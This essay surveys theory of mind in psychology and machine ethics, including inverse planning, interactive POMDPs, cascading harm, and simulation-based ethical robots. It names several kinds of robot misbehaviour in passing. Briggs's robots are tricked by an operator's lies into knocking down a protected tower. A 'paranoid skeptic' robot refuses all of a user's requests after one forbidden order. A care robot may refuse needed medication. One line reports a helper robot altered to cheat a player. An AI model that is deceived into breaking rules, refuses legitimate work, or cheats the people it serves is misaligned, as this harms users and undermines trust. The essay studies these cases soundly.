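# Theory of mind and ethical decisions among autonomous agents

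## Theory of mind, response models and cascading harm

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict what they will do. The term began in research on chimpanzees, spread to the study of child development, and is now used in robotics and artificial intelligence, where engineers build systems that act among people and other machines. A self-driving car that pulls into a gap makes other drivers brake. A language-model agent (a large language model that acts in steps through tools, messages or moves in a game) may send a message that changes what a dozen other agents do next. Such reactions can do more damage than the act that provoked them, which is a reason to think that an autonomous system must understand other minds to behave ethically among them. Whether it must depends largely on what counts as understanding a mind and which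 part of ethical behaviour that understanding would supply.

### Attributing minds

Premack and Woodruff (1978), who worked with chimpanzees, wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because an individual can use the states it infers to make predictions.

Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung overhead, lay beyond the bars, or lay behind a box, which in one version held heavy cement blocks. The trainer froze the tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came in the version with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff inferred that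 she understood that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

Premack and Woodruff also saw that other explanations would fit. Sarah had reached for plenty of things herself, so she might have picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. Or she might have picked what she would do in the actor's place. They called this empathy and described it as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, with no inference about what the actor knows. They proposed to test for it by changing the actor. If Sarah's choices changed with the person on the screen, she could not merely be picking what she would do herself. The argument about apes went on for decades. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) surveyed the studies and saw no substantial progress. Call (2001) took a middle position, arguing that chimpanzees learn cues in social situations but can also abstract from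 them to solve new problems, without necessarily understanding anyone's mental states. The same difficulty applies to machines, because correct predictions do not show how a machine arrived at them.

Developmental psychologists partly got around it with the false-belief test, in which participants predict what someone with a false belief will do. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) retells the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The children then had to point to where Maxi would look when he came home. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

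A child who points to the green cupboard has said where the chocolate is, rather than where Maxi will look for it. Leslie (2000) explains of a similar story, about a girl and her marble, that the right answer depends on both the character's desire and her belief. The test therefore has to use a false belief. When Maxi's belief is true, a child can predict his behaviour just as well with the rule "people look where the thing is", without considering what he believes or wants.

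Theory of mind also has orders, based on how deeply beliefs are nested. "She believes the road is clear" is first order, and "she believes that I believe the road is clear" is second order. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four levels of nesting were enough to make people uncomfortable.

### Theory, simulation and plain prediction

There are two main accounts of how people predict what others will do. According to theory theory, they apply innate or learned rules about behaviour, such as the rule that someone who wants a thing and believes it is in the cupboard will open the cupboard. According to simulation theory, they imagine themselves in the other person's position, use their own decision-making process to work out what they would do, and predict that the other person will do the same. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, objects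 that theory theory would require a person to store a very large number of theories about other people, which seems wasteful.

Simulation has the opposite problem, since it is easy only when the other person resembles the simulator. Premack and Woodruff point out in a footnote that someone working out what they would do as a three-year-old must already know what a three-year-old knows. A simulator therefore still needs some other way to work out what the other person believes, and the two accounts differ less in practice than their names suggest. The roboticist Alan Winfield combines them. The robots in his *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018) simulate their own next actions in full but often predict everyone else's with the simple rule that a moving agent keeps its course and speed unless an obstacle gets in its way.

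Winfield's simple rule is a response model, which is any predictor of how another agent will act given one's own action, whether or not it represents beliefs or goals. The rule predicts that the other agent will turn aside if the robot stands in its path, although it attributes to that agent only a position, a velocity and a reflex. A theory of mind used for prediction is also a response model, but an unusually elaborate one, and the added complexity has to be justified.

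Cuzzolin gives two reasons to equip machines with a theory of mind. He regards explanation as perhaps the most important, since a program that extrapolates trajectories can forecast where a pedestrian will go but cannot explain why. For an agent trying to avoid harm, though, an explanation is useful only if it leads to a better forecast or a better choice. His other reason is more relevant to such an agent, because attributing beliefs and goals might allow good predictions in rare situations, for which no record of past behaviour exists. Premack and Woodruff made the same distinction, holding that learned associations work well enough in familiar situations and that theories become useful in novel ones. Cuzzolin concedes that it is an open question how a faculty that itself develops through observation could make up for a lack of observations.

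### The formal versions

The simplest formal treatment recovers a goal from behaviour. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with the ordinary planning problem, in which an agent has a goal and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. They assume that it does so imperfectly: the better an action serves the goal, the more probable it is, and a parameter sets how strictly this holds. The observer then runs the planner backwards with Bayes' rule:

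P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The probability an observer assigns to a goal depends on how probable the goal was beforehand and how probable it makes the observed actions. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be heading for A or B, and it walks around a wall instead of through a gap that would have been a short cut to B. If an agent bound for A takes the long way round with probability 0.6 and one bound for B with probability 0.1, the odds become six to one in favour of A, and the probability of A rises to about 0.86. To predict the next move, the observer works out what an agent with each goal would do and averages over the goals, weighted by their probabilities. If the next step is upward with probability 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the forecast is 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.2, or about 0.80.

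Baker and colleagues tested the idea on sixteen people, who watched 99 animations of a dot moving through a maze and rated where it was going. A version of the model in which goals can change along the way matched their ratings best. The researchers also tested a simpler model, which assumes that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. It makes much the same predictions as the full model on many ordinary paths, so they had to design more complicated paths to tell the two apart. All of these models assume that the dot sees the whole maze, so its beliefs are always true. They infer goals but not beliefs, and would predict that Maxi looks in the green cupboard, where the chocolate actually is.

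The dot also doesn't respond to the person watching it. Once agents respond to one another, each one's best response (the action that serves it best, given what the others do) depends on choices that the others are making in the same way. Economists who study games often model this with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player acts without reasoning about the others, for example by choosing at random. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. Take a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. Anyone who follows the reasoning to the end picks 0. But in a large group of level-1 players, the winning number is 22, so a player who reasons one level further than the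 others wins and a player who picks 0 loses.

The interactive POMDP is a fuller framework that also covers uncertainty about the world. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, revises these after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In the standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent gains 10 for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger, and loses 1 for listening for a growl, which misleads it 15% of the time. If the agent has a single move, opening a door beats listening only when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

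If a second person in the room may also open doors, an ordinary POMDP can represent that person only as noise in the environment. Growls become less informative because the situation may change between them, and the agent never learns what the other person tends to do. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) therefore extends the agent's beliefs to cover the other agent. The agent assigns a probability to each pair of a world state and a model of the other agent, rather than to each world state alone. After each move, it computes for each pair what the other agent would have done, how the two actions together would have changed the world, and what the other agent would then have seen and come to believe. It raises or lowers the pair's probability according to how well these predictions fit its own latest observation.

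The models fall into two classes, which correspond closely to theory of mind and plain prediction. Intentional models ascribe beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the other agent, while subintentional models do not. The simplest subintentional models assume that every action is equally likely or that the other agent draws its actions from some fixed distribution. They cannot predict a reaction because they ignore what has just happened. A model that treats the other agent as a finite-state controller, which switches between a few modes according to what it observes, can predict a reaction without ascribing any beliefs to the agent.

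Agent A's intentional model of agent B may contain B's model of A, which in turn contains A's model of B, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept that an exact solution is then computable only in the limit, so any program that has to finish must stop the nesting at some level. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes the usual construction, which builds from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent adds models of the other agent at level 0, and each further level adds models of the other agent from the level below. The number of models grows quickly, so an agent that considers ten candidate models at each of three levels has a thousand at the deepest level.

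Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi report that their agents do at least as well as ordinary POMDP agents and usually better. They show this in versions of the tiger game, where it is easy to choose a sensible set of candidate models of the other agent. Outside such a game, the agent may have no candidate model that resembles the other party, and calculating more carefully will not help.

### Harm that passes along a line

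Cascading harm is harm that grows because one agent's reaction sets off further harmful reactions. A small example shows what an agent needs to foresee. An act produces a gain of 3 and direct harm of 1. Three other agents stand in a line. The first reacts with probability 0.8, and each of the others reacts with probability 0.8 if the one before it reacted. Each reaction does harm of 2.

The first neighbour reacts with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the third with probability 0.512. The expected number of reactions is therefore 1.952, and their expected harm is about 3.9. Including this harm lowers the act's estimated value from +2 to about −1.9.

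| What the agent counts | Expected cost of reactions | Net value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 0 | +2.0 |
| The first neighbour only, at 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.4 |
| All three neighbours, at 0.8 | 3.9 | −1.9 |
| All three neighbours, at 0.3 | 0.8 | +1.2 |

An agent can go wrong even when it thinks about others. If it puts the probability at 0.3 and follows the chain to the end, it computes about +1.2 and wrongly acts. If it has the right probability but stops after the first neighbour, it computes +0.4 and makes the same mistake. The break-even probability is about 0.54, so the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of that figure. The shape of the chain also matters. With a probability of 0.8, the expected cost levels off at 8 in an endless line, but if every reaction provokes two further agents instead of one, the expected number of reactions grows by 60% at each step until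 there is nobody left to react.

None of this arithmetic mentions a belief. The agent could have got the 0.8 by counting how often neighbours reacted in the past, and it would then refrain for the right reason with no theory of mind whatever. Beliefs become useful when the agent asks what would change the number. Suppose the first neighbour reacts because he takes the act for an attack, and would react with probability only 0.1 if he knew that it was harmless. Telling him so beforehand cuts the expected cost of the whole chain to about 0.5 and makes the act worth about +1.5. An agent with nothing except the old frequencies would never find this option. (One whose records included acts that came with an explanation might find it, again without any model of a mind.)

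### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that ethical agents need a theory of mind can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One claim is that judging a situation correctly requires theory of mind. This is plausible when the moral description of an event depends on someone's state of mind. A shove may be a rescue or an assault, and a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such cases, in which an observer infers from movements alone whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. The claim is much weaker for harms that are plain without inferring anyone's state of mind, such as a vehicle blocking an ambulance.

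The example of the three neighbours supports the claim that an agent must forecast enough of the others' reactions to foresee the consequences of its actions. The stronger claim, that these forecasts require theory of mind, would need a case in which a good response model fails and attributing beliefs succeeds. Winfield holds that a robot may not need theory of mind to behave ethically, but that the ability to predict others' intentions would greatly help and would probably widen the range of its ethical responses.

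The example counts directly against the most ambitious claim, that theory of mind is enough to produce restraint. Foresight restrains an agent only if the agent counts the foreseen harm as a reason against acting. If the gain of 3 goes to the agent and all the harm falls on others, an agent that cares only about its own gain can compute every probability correctly and still value the action at +3. An agent that wanted to do damage would use the same forecast to choose which neighbour to provoke.

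Even an agent that gives the harm weight may fail to use what it has inferred. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another's mental state or behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. The functional kind is applied theory of mind, which means using a correct inference about another's mind to predict behaviour or choose an action, rather than only stating it. Their example, taken from Matthew Riemer and colleagues, is an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who only plays rock. A person who notices this starts to play paper, but a language model, they suggest, may say that the opponent will play rock and then play scissors. A high score on a question-and-answer test therefore does not show how a model will act. In the example of the three neighbours, the same failure would be an agent that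 correctly puts the chance of a reaction at 0.8, says so when asked, and goes ahead with the act.

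## A robot deceived by its operator, and the argument that ethics needs belief modelling

An agent can do harm by ignoring a harmful reaction it foresees, but it can also do harm by applying a sound principle to false facts. Gordon Briggs, a researcher at Tufts University, built a thought experiment on the second kind of failure in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012). Machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines moral principles, had mostly studied how a system should choose once it knows the relevant details, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. Briggs asks what happens when the robot must work out those details itself, among people who may want to mislead it.

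### One rule and a series of robots

Briggs keeps the ethics trivial so that any wrong act must come from the robot's beliefs about the situation, not from its moral reasoning. A room holds several towers of soda cans in different colours, and the robot knows who owns each one. Its only rule is that it is unethical to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The operator owns every tower except the red one, whose owner is absent.

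The first robot refuses a direct order to knock down the red tower. The operator then steers it in front of the tower with simple movement commands and tells it to go straight, and it drives through the cans. It had no rule connecting "go straight" with a collapse. A programmer can add one, but that rule might fail if the red tower is hidden behind another or a neighbouring tower topples into it. Briggs treats this as a case of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining them all. A robot that checked every possible trick would be paralysed. His example is a robotic weapon that computes millions of ways its operators might misuse it while an enemy attacks.

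In the next example, the programmer has closed that gap. The robot, GI-1 (for "gullible idiot"), believes whatever its operator says, as most dialogue systems do when they help someone book a flight. It refuses to drive into the red tower, but when the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, it believes him and knocks the tower down.

GI-2 can test its own sensors and trusts them over what it is told, so the same lie fails. The operator then falsely claims that the former owner told him just before the experiment that he could have the red tower. GI-2 cannot use its cameras to disprove this, and it knocks the tower down too.

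The third version, GI/PS-1, adds a "paranoid skeptic". Once someone gives the robot a forbidden order, it stops believing anything that person says. The dishonest operator gives up, but ordinary users soon complain that the robot becomes useless. One of them had forgotten which tower was which and could not explain the mistake because the robot no longer believed anything that user said.

Briggs concludes that the robot has to tell a deliberate violation from an accidental one. For this it must establish three facts about the operator:

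1. The operator knows the rule against knocking down other people's towers.
2. The operator realises that the command just given will bring down the protected tower.
3. Knowing both, the operator still wants the robot to carry it out.

The robot might find out by asking. When the operator tells it to go straight, it could object that this would knock down the red tower, and a forgetful operator would apologise. Briggs admits that the robot would then be judging the operator's honesty from the operator's own statements, and he offers no complete solution. He points to work by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on doctors whose patients may be lying to get painkillers. They propose that the listener form several hypotheses about the speaker's state of mind, such as ignorance or ill intent, and test them against what the speaker says.

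Briggs concludes that even a perfect ethical reasoner behaves unethically if its inputs are wrong, and that where people are involved, the robot must infer their beliefs and intentions to get correct inputs. He calls this ability necessary, along with a solution to the frame problem.

### Would a register of owners do?

The first part is hard to dispute, but the can tower examples do not establish the second. The robot could avoid the trick with the movement commands by predicting physical effects better, and it could detect the lie about the colour with a sensor test. Only the story about the former owner seems to require insight into the operator's mind, and even there the robot needs to determine who owns the tower. The three facts do not settle this, because an honest operator may have misunderstood the former owner, and a malicious one may really have been given the tower.

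As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance that the red tower has changed hands. An honest operator reports a real transfer 90% of the time and, when there has been none, wrongly reports one 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, this operator's claim to the tower raises the probability of a transfer to about 65%. The same claim from a deceiver who makes it 90% of the time, whether or not it is true, leaves the probability at 2%. Knowing the operator's character therefore helps, but a robot that believed the claim because it knew the operator was honest would still be wrong about a third of the time. If a register of owners lists 99% of real transfers and wrongly lists one in 0.1% of cases where none occurred, an entry raises the probability to about 95%, whatever the operator believes or wants.

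GI/PS-1 could also be fixed more simply. It mistakenly distrusts everything a person says after one forbidden order. It could instead demand proof of ownership and keep listening to everything else. When the user who mixed up the towers says he meant the blue one, the robot would look up the blue tower and proceed. It would not have to decide whether the first order was malicious, because the rule protects the red tower in either case.

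Somebody has to keep a register accurate, and it doesn't protect against an operator who finds a physical consequence that the programmers overlooked. An estimate of the operator's intent would help there. Briggs suggests that a robot could keep a measure of its trust in each operator and use it to decide how much effort to spend looking for manipulation. But a count of past violations might serve as a rough measure of trust without requiring the robot to infer beliefs.

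The robot's simplest defence is to refuse whatever it cannot verify. This works in the can room, where leaving the tower standing harms nobody, but it works much less well in a sickroom. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, describes a care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, but the connection is down, and it knows that this drug would be appropriate and harmless. If it refuses, the patient suffers needlessly. Adding "do nothing" to the list of forbidden actions does not help, since every remaining action may also be forbidden. A better model of the patient's mind would not solve the problem, because the robot already knows what the patient wants and why.

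Briggs discusses a different safeguard, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots. A human may override the robot's ethical controls, but only by entering credentials that identify the person for later review. The robot does not have to infer anyone's intentions. This safeguard might have saved Scheutz's patient if an authorised person had been at the bedside, but it would not stop an operator who doesn't mind being caught. Users may resent a robot that refuses orders, though Scheutz reports that people in his laboratory's experiments accepted a robot's disobedience when it served the team's goal and the robot justified it.

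Briggs's second claim is much stronger when the moral rule itself refers to someone's state of mind. He mentions peacekeeping, where a robot may have to tell combatants from non-combatants by their intentions. A hostile purpose is part of what makes someone a combatant, and the robot can't look that up in a register. It can check for evidence of the intention, such as a weapon or a uniform, but it still has to infer the intention from that evidence.

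A separate argument for belief modelling comes from formal logic. The doctrine of double effect permits some actions that have both good and bad results, if the agent intends only the good ones and they greatly outweigh the bad. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, point out that a program applying such principles needs a logic that can represent beliefs, intentions and obligations, and when an agent holds them. In their version, the agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net benefit is large enough, and it must not use the harm as a means unless it knows the harm falls only on itself. These conditions concern only the acting agent's own beliefs and intentions, so a robot could satisfy them all without knowing what its operator is thinking.

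### Moral judgement and mind-reading in people

Blair (1996), in *Brief report: Morality in the autistic child*, found that autistic children distinguished moral from conventional wrongs whether they passed or failed false-belief tests. Hitting a classmate is a moral wrong, which most children condemn even if a teacher allows it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. If moral judgement as a whole depended on theory of mind, the children who failed the tests should have struggled to make this distinction.

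Children who could not say where Maxi would look for his chocolate could therefore still tell harm from mere rule-breaking. They may rely on something simpler than belief attribution, perhaps an emotional reaction to other people's distress, since autistic children show the physical signs of empathy.

Accidents are harder to judge. According to *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, the psychologist Jean Piaget found that children up to the age of six judge culpability by consequences, and only later by intentions. The psychologist Liane Young and her colleagues study adults' judgments using stories in which intentions and consequences differ. In one, retold in The Transmitter's *‘Mind blindness’ affects moral reasoning in autism*, Mary asks Grace for the sugar at a chemical plant. Grace passes her a dispenser labelled "Sugar", which contains poison, and Mary dies. Most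 people don't blame Grace, because she didn't know about the poison. Twenty-four autistic adults who read twenty such stories tended to judge accidental harm more harshly than most people do, although they passed false-belief tests easily.

So a person can recognise a false belief on a test but still give it little weight in a moral verdict, which is a gap in applied theory of mind. Judging Grace fairly requires theory of mind because it depends on what she knew, and formal definitions of blame have the same requirement. But Grace is in much the same position as GI-1, since she also meant no harm and acted on a false report. A check on the dispenser's contents would have saved Mary, and it would have required hardly any theory of mind.

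Research on psychopathy suggests that understanding minds does not produce restraint. In *Theory of mind and psychopathy*, Richell, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) gave the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test to psychopathic and matched non-psychopathic individuals and found no general impairment in the psychopathic group. Participants in this test see only the eyes of a face and choose which of four words best fits what the person is thinking or feeling (Sharp and Vanwoerden, 2014). Sharp and Vanwoerden also cite a study in which psychopathic adults showed no deficit on stories about characters' mental states. Other research has found that psychopathic people react less strongly to distress and have difficulty with the moral–conventional distinction that the autistic children managed. Together, the findings on autistic children and psychopathic people suggest that either the ability to understand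 minds or the ability to make this moral distinction can be impaired without the other.

More recently, PsyPost's *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability* reported on a study in which adults who described themselves as more callous did better on a test of interpreting social situations. Because the traits were self-reported, this does not show that callousness improves understanding. Results for antisocial people in general are less consistent than those for psychopathy. *Theory of mind and mentalizing ability in antisocial personality disorders* (2004), a study of 89 men with antisocial personality disorder and 20 controls, noted that earlier work had found impairments in some antisocial groups and none in others.

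These findings depend on what the tests measure. Choosing a word for a pair of eyes involves neither a false belief nor a prediction of what anyone will do. False-belief tests come closer to measuring belief modelling, but scores on them rise with verbal ability, so a child may fail because the story is hard to follow. This weakens Blair's result somewhat, because some of the children who failed may have understood more about minds than their scores indicated. Luckett, Powell and colleagues, in *Do Children with Autism Who Pass False Belief Tasks Understand the Mind as Active Interpreter?*, criticise research for concentrating on a narrow range of situations, especially ones in which a person knows about something only by having seen it. A child might pass tests based on those situations by using a rule about who was looking where.

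Researchers have also become more careful about describing autistic differences as deficits. An early paper, *The autistic child's theory of mind*, reported that 80% of autistic children were impaired at first-order belief attribution and the remaining 20% were severely impaired at the second order. It presented autism as a possible case of specific developmental delay. A later paper, *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, cites earlier findings that autistic and non-autistic children reach similar moral judgements but justify them differently, with autistic children more often repeating the story or giving a concrete reason. It also cites autistic adults who associate their condition with loyalty, honesty and empathy, particularly towards other autistic people and animals.

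*Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* discusses an experiment in which young people read three-line stories about a child's character, behaviour and the outcome, and judged which child was better or worse. The autistic participants relied consistently on behaviour, while the others also used the description of character. The paper calls the autistic participants' reasoning more rational, where an older paper might have called it a failure to integrate social information. Neither interpretation supports the idea that autistic people lack morality, and a robot designer who cites autistic people as a model of ethics without theory of mind is relying on a description that the field has partly abandoned.

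### The cost of modelling every mind

Even where inferring beliefs would help, a machine may be unable to do it in full. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) asks how the number of steps needed to solve ethical problems grows with their size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if that number grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square, and intractable if it grows exponentially. For example, a salad bar with thirty ingredients allows more than a billion different salads, and someone who imagined one every second would need about 34 years to find the best.

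Nested beliefs grow in this way. An interactive POMDP with four models at each of four levels requires the agent to solve 4⁴ = 256 ordinary POMDPs. Each is generally intractable even when the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and without a limit, no algorithm can find the best plan in every case.

A robot may not need an exact answer. Stenseke (2025) writes in *How to build nice robots* that a morally capable machine might need to approximate others' beliefs, intentions and desires. But even an approximate probability can be intractable to compute in an arbitrary Bayesian network, a common way to represent uncertain causes as a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it.

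These are worst-case results, however, and a problem's structure can make it much easier. When the network is a simple chain, a program can work along it one link at a time, and the effort grows only in proportion to its length. The line of three neighbours who might react to one another is such a chain. Modelling Briggs's operator takes even less computation, since three yes-or-no facts have only eight combinations. The difficulty there is the poor quality of the evidence, which more computing power would not improve.

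Agents may not need to reason many levels deep either. Stenseke cites simulations of negotiation and rock-paper-scissors by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues, in which computational agents gained no notable advantage from reasoning beyond the second level. Colin Camerer and colleagues fitted a model to human play in many games and estimated an average depth of 1.5. Later experiments showed that people reason at the highest level available in some settings, so 1.5 is not a fixed human limit, but it does suggest that people manage much of social life with shallow models. Winfield's robots similarly use a simple rule to predict other agents.

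However, nobody can guarantee that a simplified model fits the world. Stenseke notes that a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply only if the agent can tell that the situation really is X, which is where GI-1 and GI-2 went wrong. Similarly, a computer could check two possible actions against five preferences for each of eight billion people in 80 billion steps, but finding out what those people prefer would be harder.

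Given these difficulties, Stenseke suggests that it may be easier to design systems in which agents naturally behave well than to build agents that can work out how to behave well in any situation. Traffic lights are his simplest example. If one driver has a red light and the other a green one, neither gains by disobeying or has to work out what the other believes.

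## Robots that simulate others before they act

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that simulates its possible moves before making one. They wanted it to put itself at risk to keep someone else from harm. Winfield and colleagues later used the same kind of mechanism to steer robots through a crowded corridor and past each other, and to help a player win a game. They also found that changing one line of code made the helper robot cheat the player.

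### The consequence engine

Winfield and colleagues call the mechanism a consequence engine, a simulator containing a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving around. A tracking system supplies everyone's current position and heading. The engine then simulates the robot carrying out one of its possible next actions while the others move as their models predict. It scores the danger to each party from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), resets the simulation and tries the next action. After testing them all, it passes the results to the robot's ordinary controller, which picks an action. The controller can run the robot without the engine, but it cannot then compare consequences in advance.

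In their worked example, a human is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls into the hole |

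A robot that considered only its own safety would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues add a rule that puts the human's safety first. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the human. In this case, it drives into her before she reaches the hole.

A robot that added the two scores would also move ahead and to the right, since that action has the lowest total. The methods differ when a rescue is more dangerous for the robot. If the collision would destroy the robot (10) and still leave the human's danger score at 4, the total would be 14. A robot that added the scores would then stand still, while one that followed the rule would attempt the rescue. The robot following the rule would even sacrifice itself to lower the human's score from 4 to 3.

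The choice also depends on the prediction that the human will keep walking. If she has seen the hole and is about to stop, only the collision endangers her, and the rule forbids it. But as written, the rule would then let the robot drive into the hole, because the robot's safety counts only when every action leaves the human equally safe. The rule needs a tie-breaker to choose among the actions that are safest for the human.

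### Rescuing one robot, and failing to choose between two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots made for teaching. They marked out a virtual hole 60 cm square, which only the rescuer could detect. A second e-puck, standing in for the human, drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way.

The simulator ran on a laptop, about 600 times faster than real time. The engine refreshed its predictions every 0.5 seconds, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement per refresh. This was enough to compare about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each, in which time the rescuer could travel at most a metre. The actions were points on a grid around the hole and the robot's destination.

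On its own, the rescuer steered round the hole every time. In every run where the second robot headed for the hole, the rescuer left its route, deflected the other robot and then continued to its destination. It used a crude prediction in which the other robot held its course and speed. The real robot did not drive perfectly straight, but the engine discarded its predictions at each refresh, and the errors shrank as the robots approached each other.

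The endangered robot could not detect the hole, but the rescuer did not represent the other robot's ignorance. Winfield describes a later version in which the rescuer calls out "danger!" and, if the other robot replies that it has understood, reclassifies it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it continue. This is a small step towards belief modelling and prevents needless rescues, but a programmer could get the same behaviour from a rule to leave alone any robot that acknowledges a warning.

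Predicting a straight path was enough for a rescue in the trials, but the robot may not have needed a simulator. A simple rule to drive between the hole and anyone approaching it might also have worked, but Winfield and colleagues did not test one.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to two Naos, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall. They programmed one with the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect humans, to obey them unless that would harm a human, and to protect itself when neither duty forbids it. This robot also inferred the other Nao's goal by comparing the direction of the other's gaze with the directions of two tables and assuming that the other was heading for the closer match. It then simulated walking to each table and to three points along the other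 Nao's path.

Without an order, the robot avoided the dangerous table, but it walked there when told to. When the other Nao headed for danger, the robot intercepted it, even if it had orders to go elsewhere, and carried out those orders afterwards. The robot predicted the same danger to itself with or without an order, and the ranking of the laws determined whether it acted on that prediction.

The 2014 experiment also included a third trial, in which two robots headed for the hole at once from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one robot in 19 (about 58%), including 3 (9%) in which it saved both, and saved neither in the other 14. In one of those 14 runs, the engine favoured neither robot, and the rescuer tried to reach both and missed both.

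Winfield and colleagues had expected worse results, and they attribute the successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first and sent the rescuer to help it. If time remained, the rescuer then went to help the other.

The Naos dithered in the same way. In three of five runs, the rescuer set off towards one endangered robot and then turned back for the other. Winfield calls the rescuer "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to the engine, which keeps re-evaluating the consequences and may choose a new action every second. The engine's code already let the robot switch only if the best option beat the next best by a margin, but this did not stop the dithering.

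Better predictions would not have helped, because the two robots were in equal danger. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between them because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering considerations. That is a good reason not to let an engineer decide whose life counts for more, but a weaker reason to let the rescuer save nobody, since the robot could choose at random and stick to its choice without favouring either party. The noise already produced such a choice in many of the runs, but not reliably.

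### A crowded corridor

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, compared the engine with a simpler controller, which the rescue trials had not done. One e-puck had to travel the length of a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide while five others drove about. It counted as in danger whenever another robot came within 22 cm. With the simpler controller, it drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Blum and colleagues ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

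| Average per run | Without the engine | With the engine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots: share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | |
| Real robots: distance | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | +37% |
| Real robots: time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | +61% |
| Simulation: share of time in danger | 22.3% | 0.35% | |
| Simulation: distance | 1.93 m | 2.45 m | +27% |
| Simulation: time | 25.3 s | 35.8 s | +41% |

A longer run lowers the share of time a robot spends in danger even if it has just as many close encounters. But the number of seconds in danger also fell, from about 5 to less than 1 with the real robots. Winfield later said that the risk fell to zero, which is nearly true of the simulation but not of the real robots.

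Blum and colleagues reported that the robot took about 50% more time and travelled about 30% farther, figures between the real and simulated results. Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind* reported that the robot took "50 percent longer" to cross the corridor, which refers to time and understates the delay for the real robots. Distance increased less than time because the robot could stop and wait.

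The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler robot. The robot with the engine received everyone's position from overhead cameras, while the simpler robot relied on sensors whose range was much shorter than the 22 cm safety distance, so it could not detect most of the intrusions that counted against it. A fairer test would have given the simpler robot the same camera data and had it keep its distance without predicting anything. Some of the improvement may come from better information rather than prediction.

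The engine also predicted how the other robots would react to the walls and to one another. It could predict, for example, that one robot would swerve to avoid another and end up in the path of the engine's own robot. An agent needs the same ability to predict cascading harm, although a swerve in the corridor did no damage in itself. The simulated robots ran exactly the same control code as the real ones, which is an unusual advantage because no such copy exists for a pedestrian. Blum and colleagues suggest that their robots resemble, at best, people absorbed in their smartphones.

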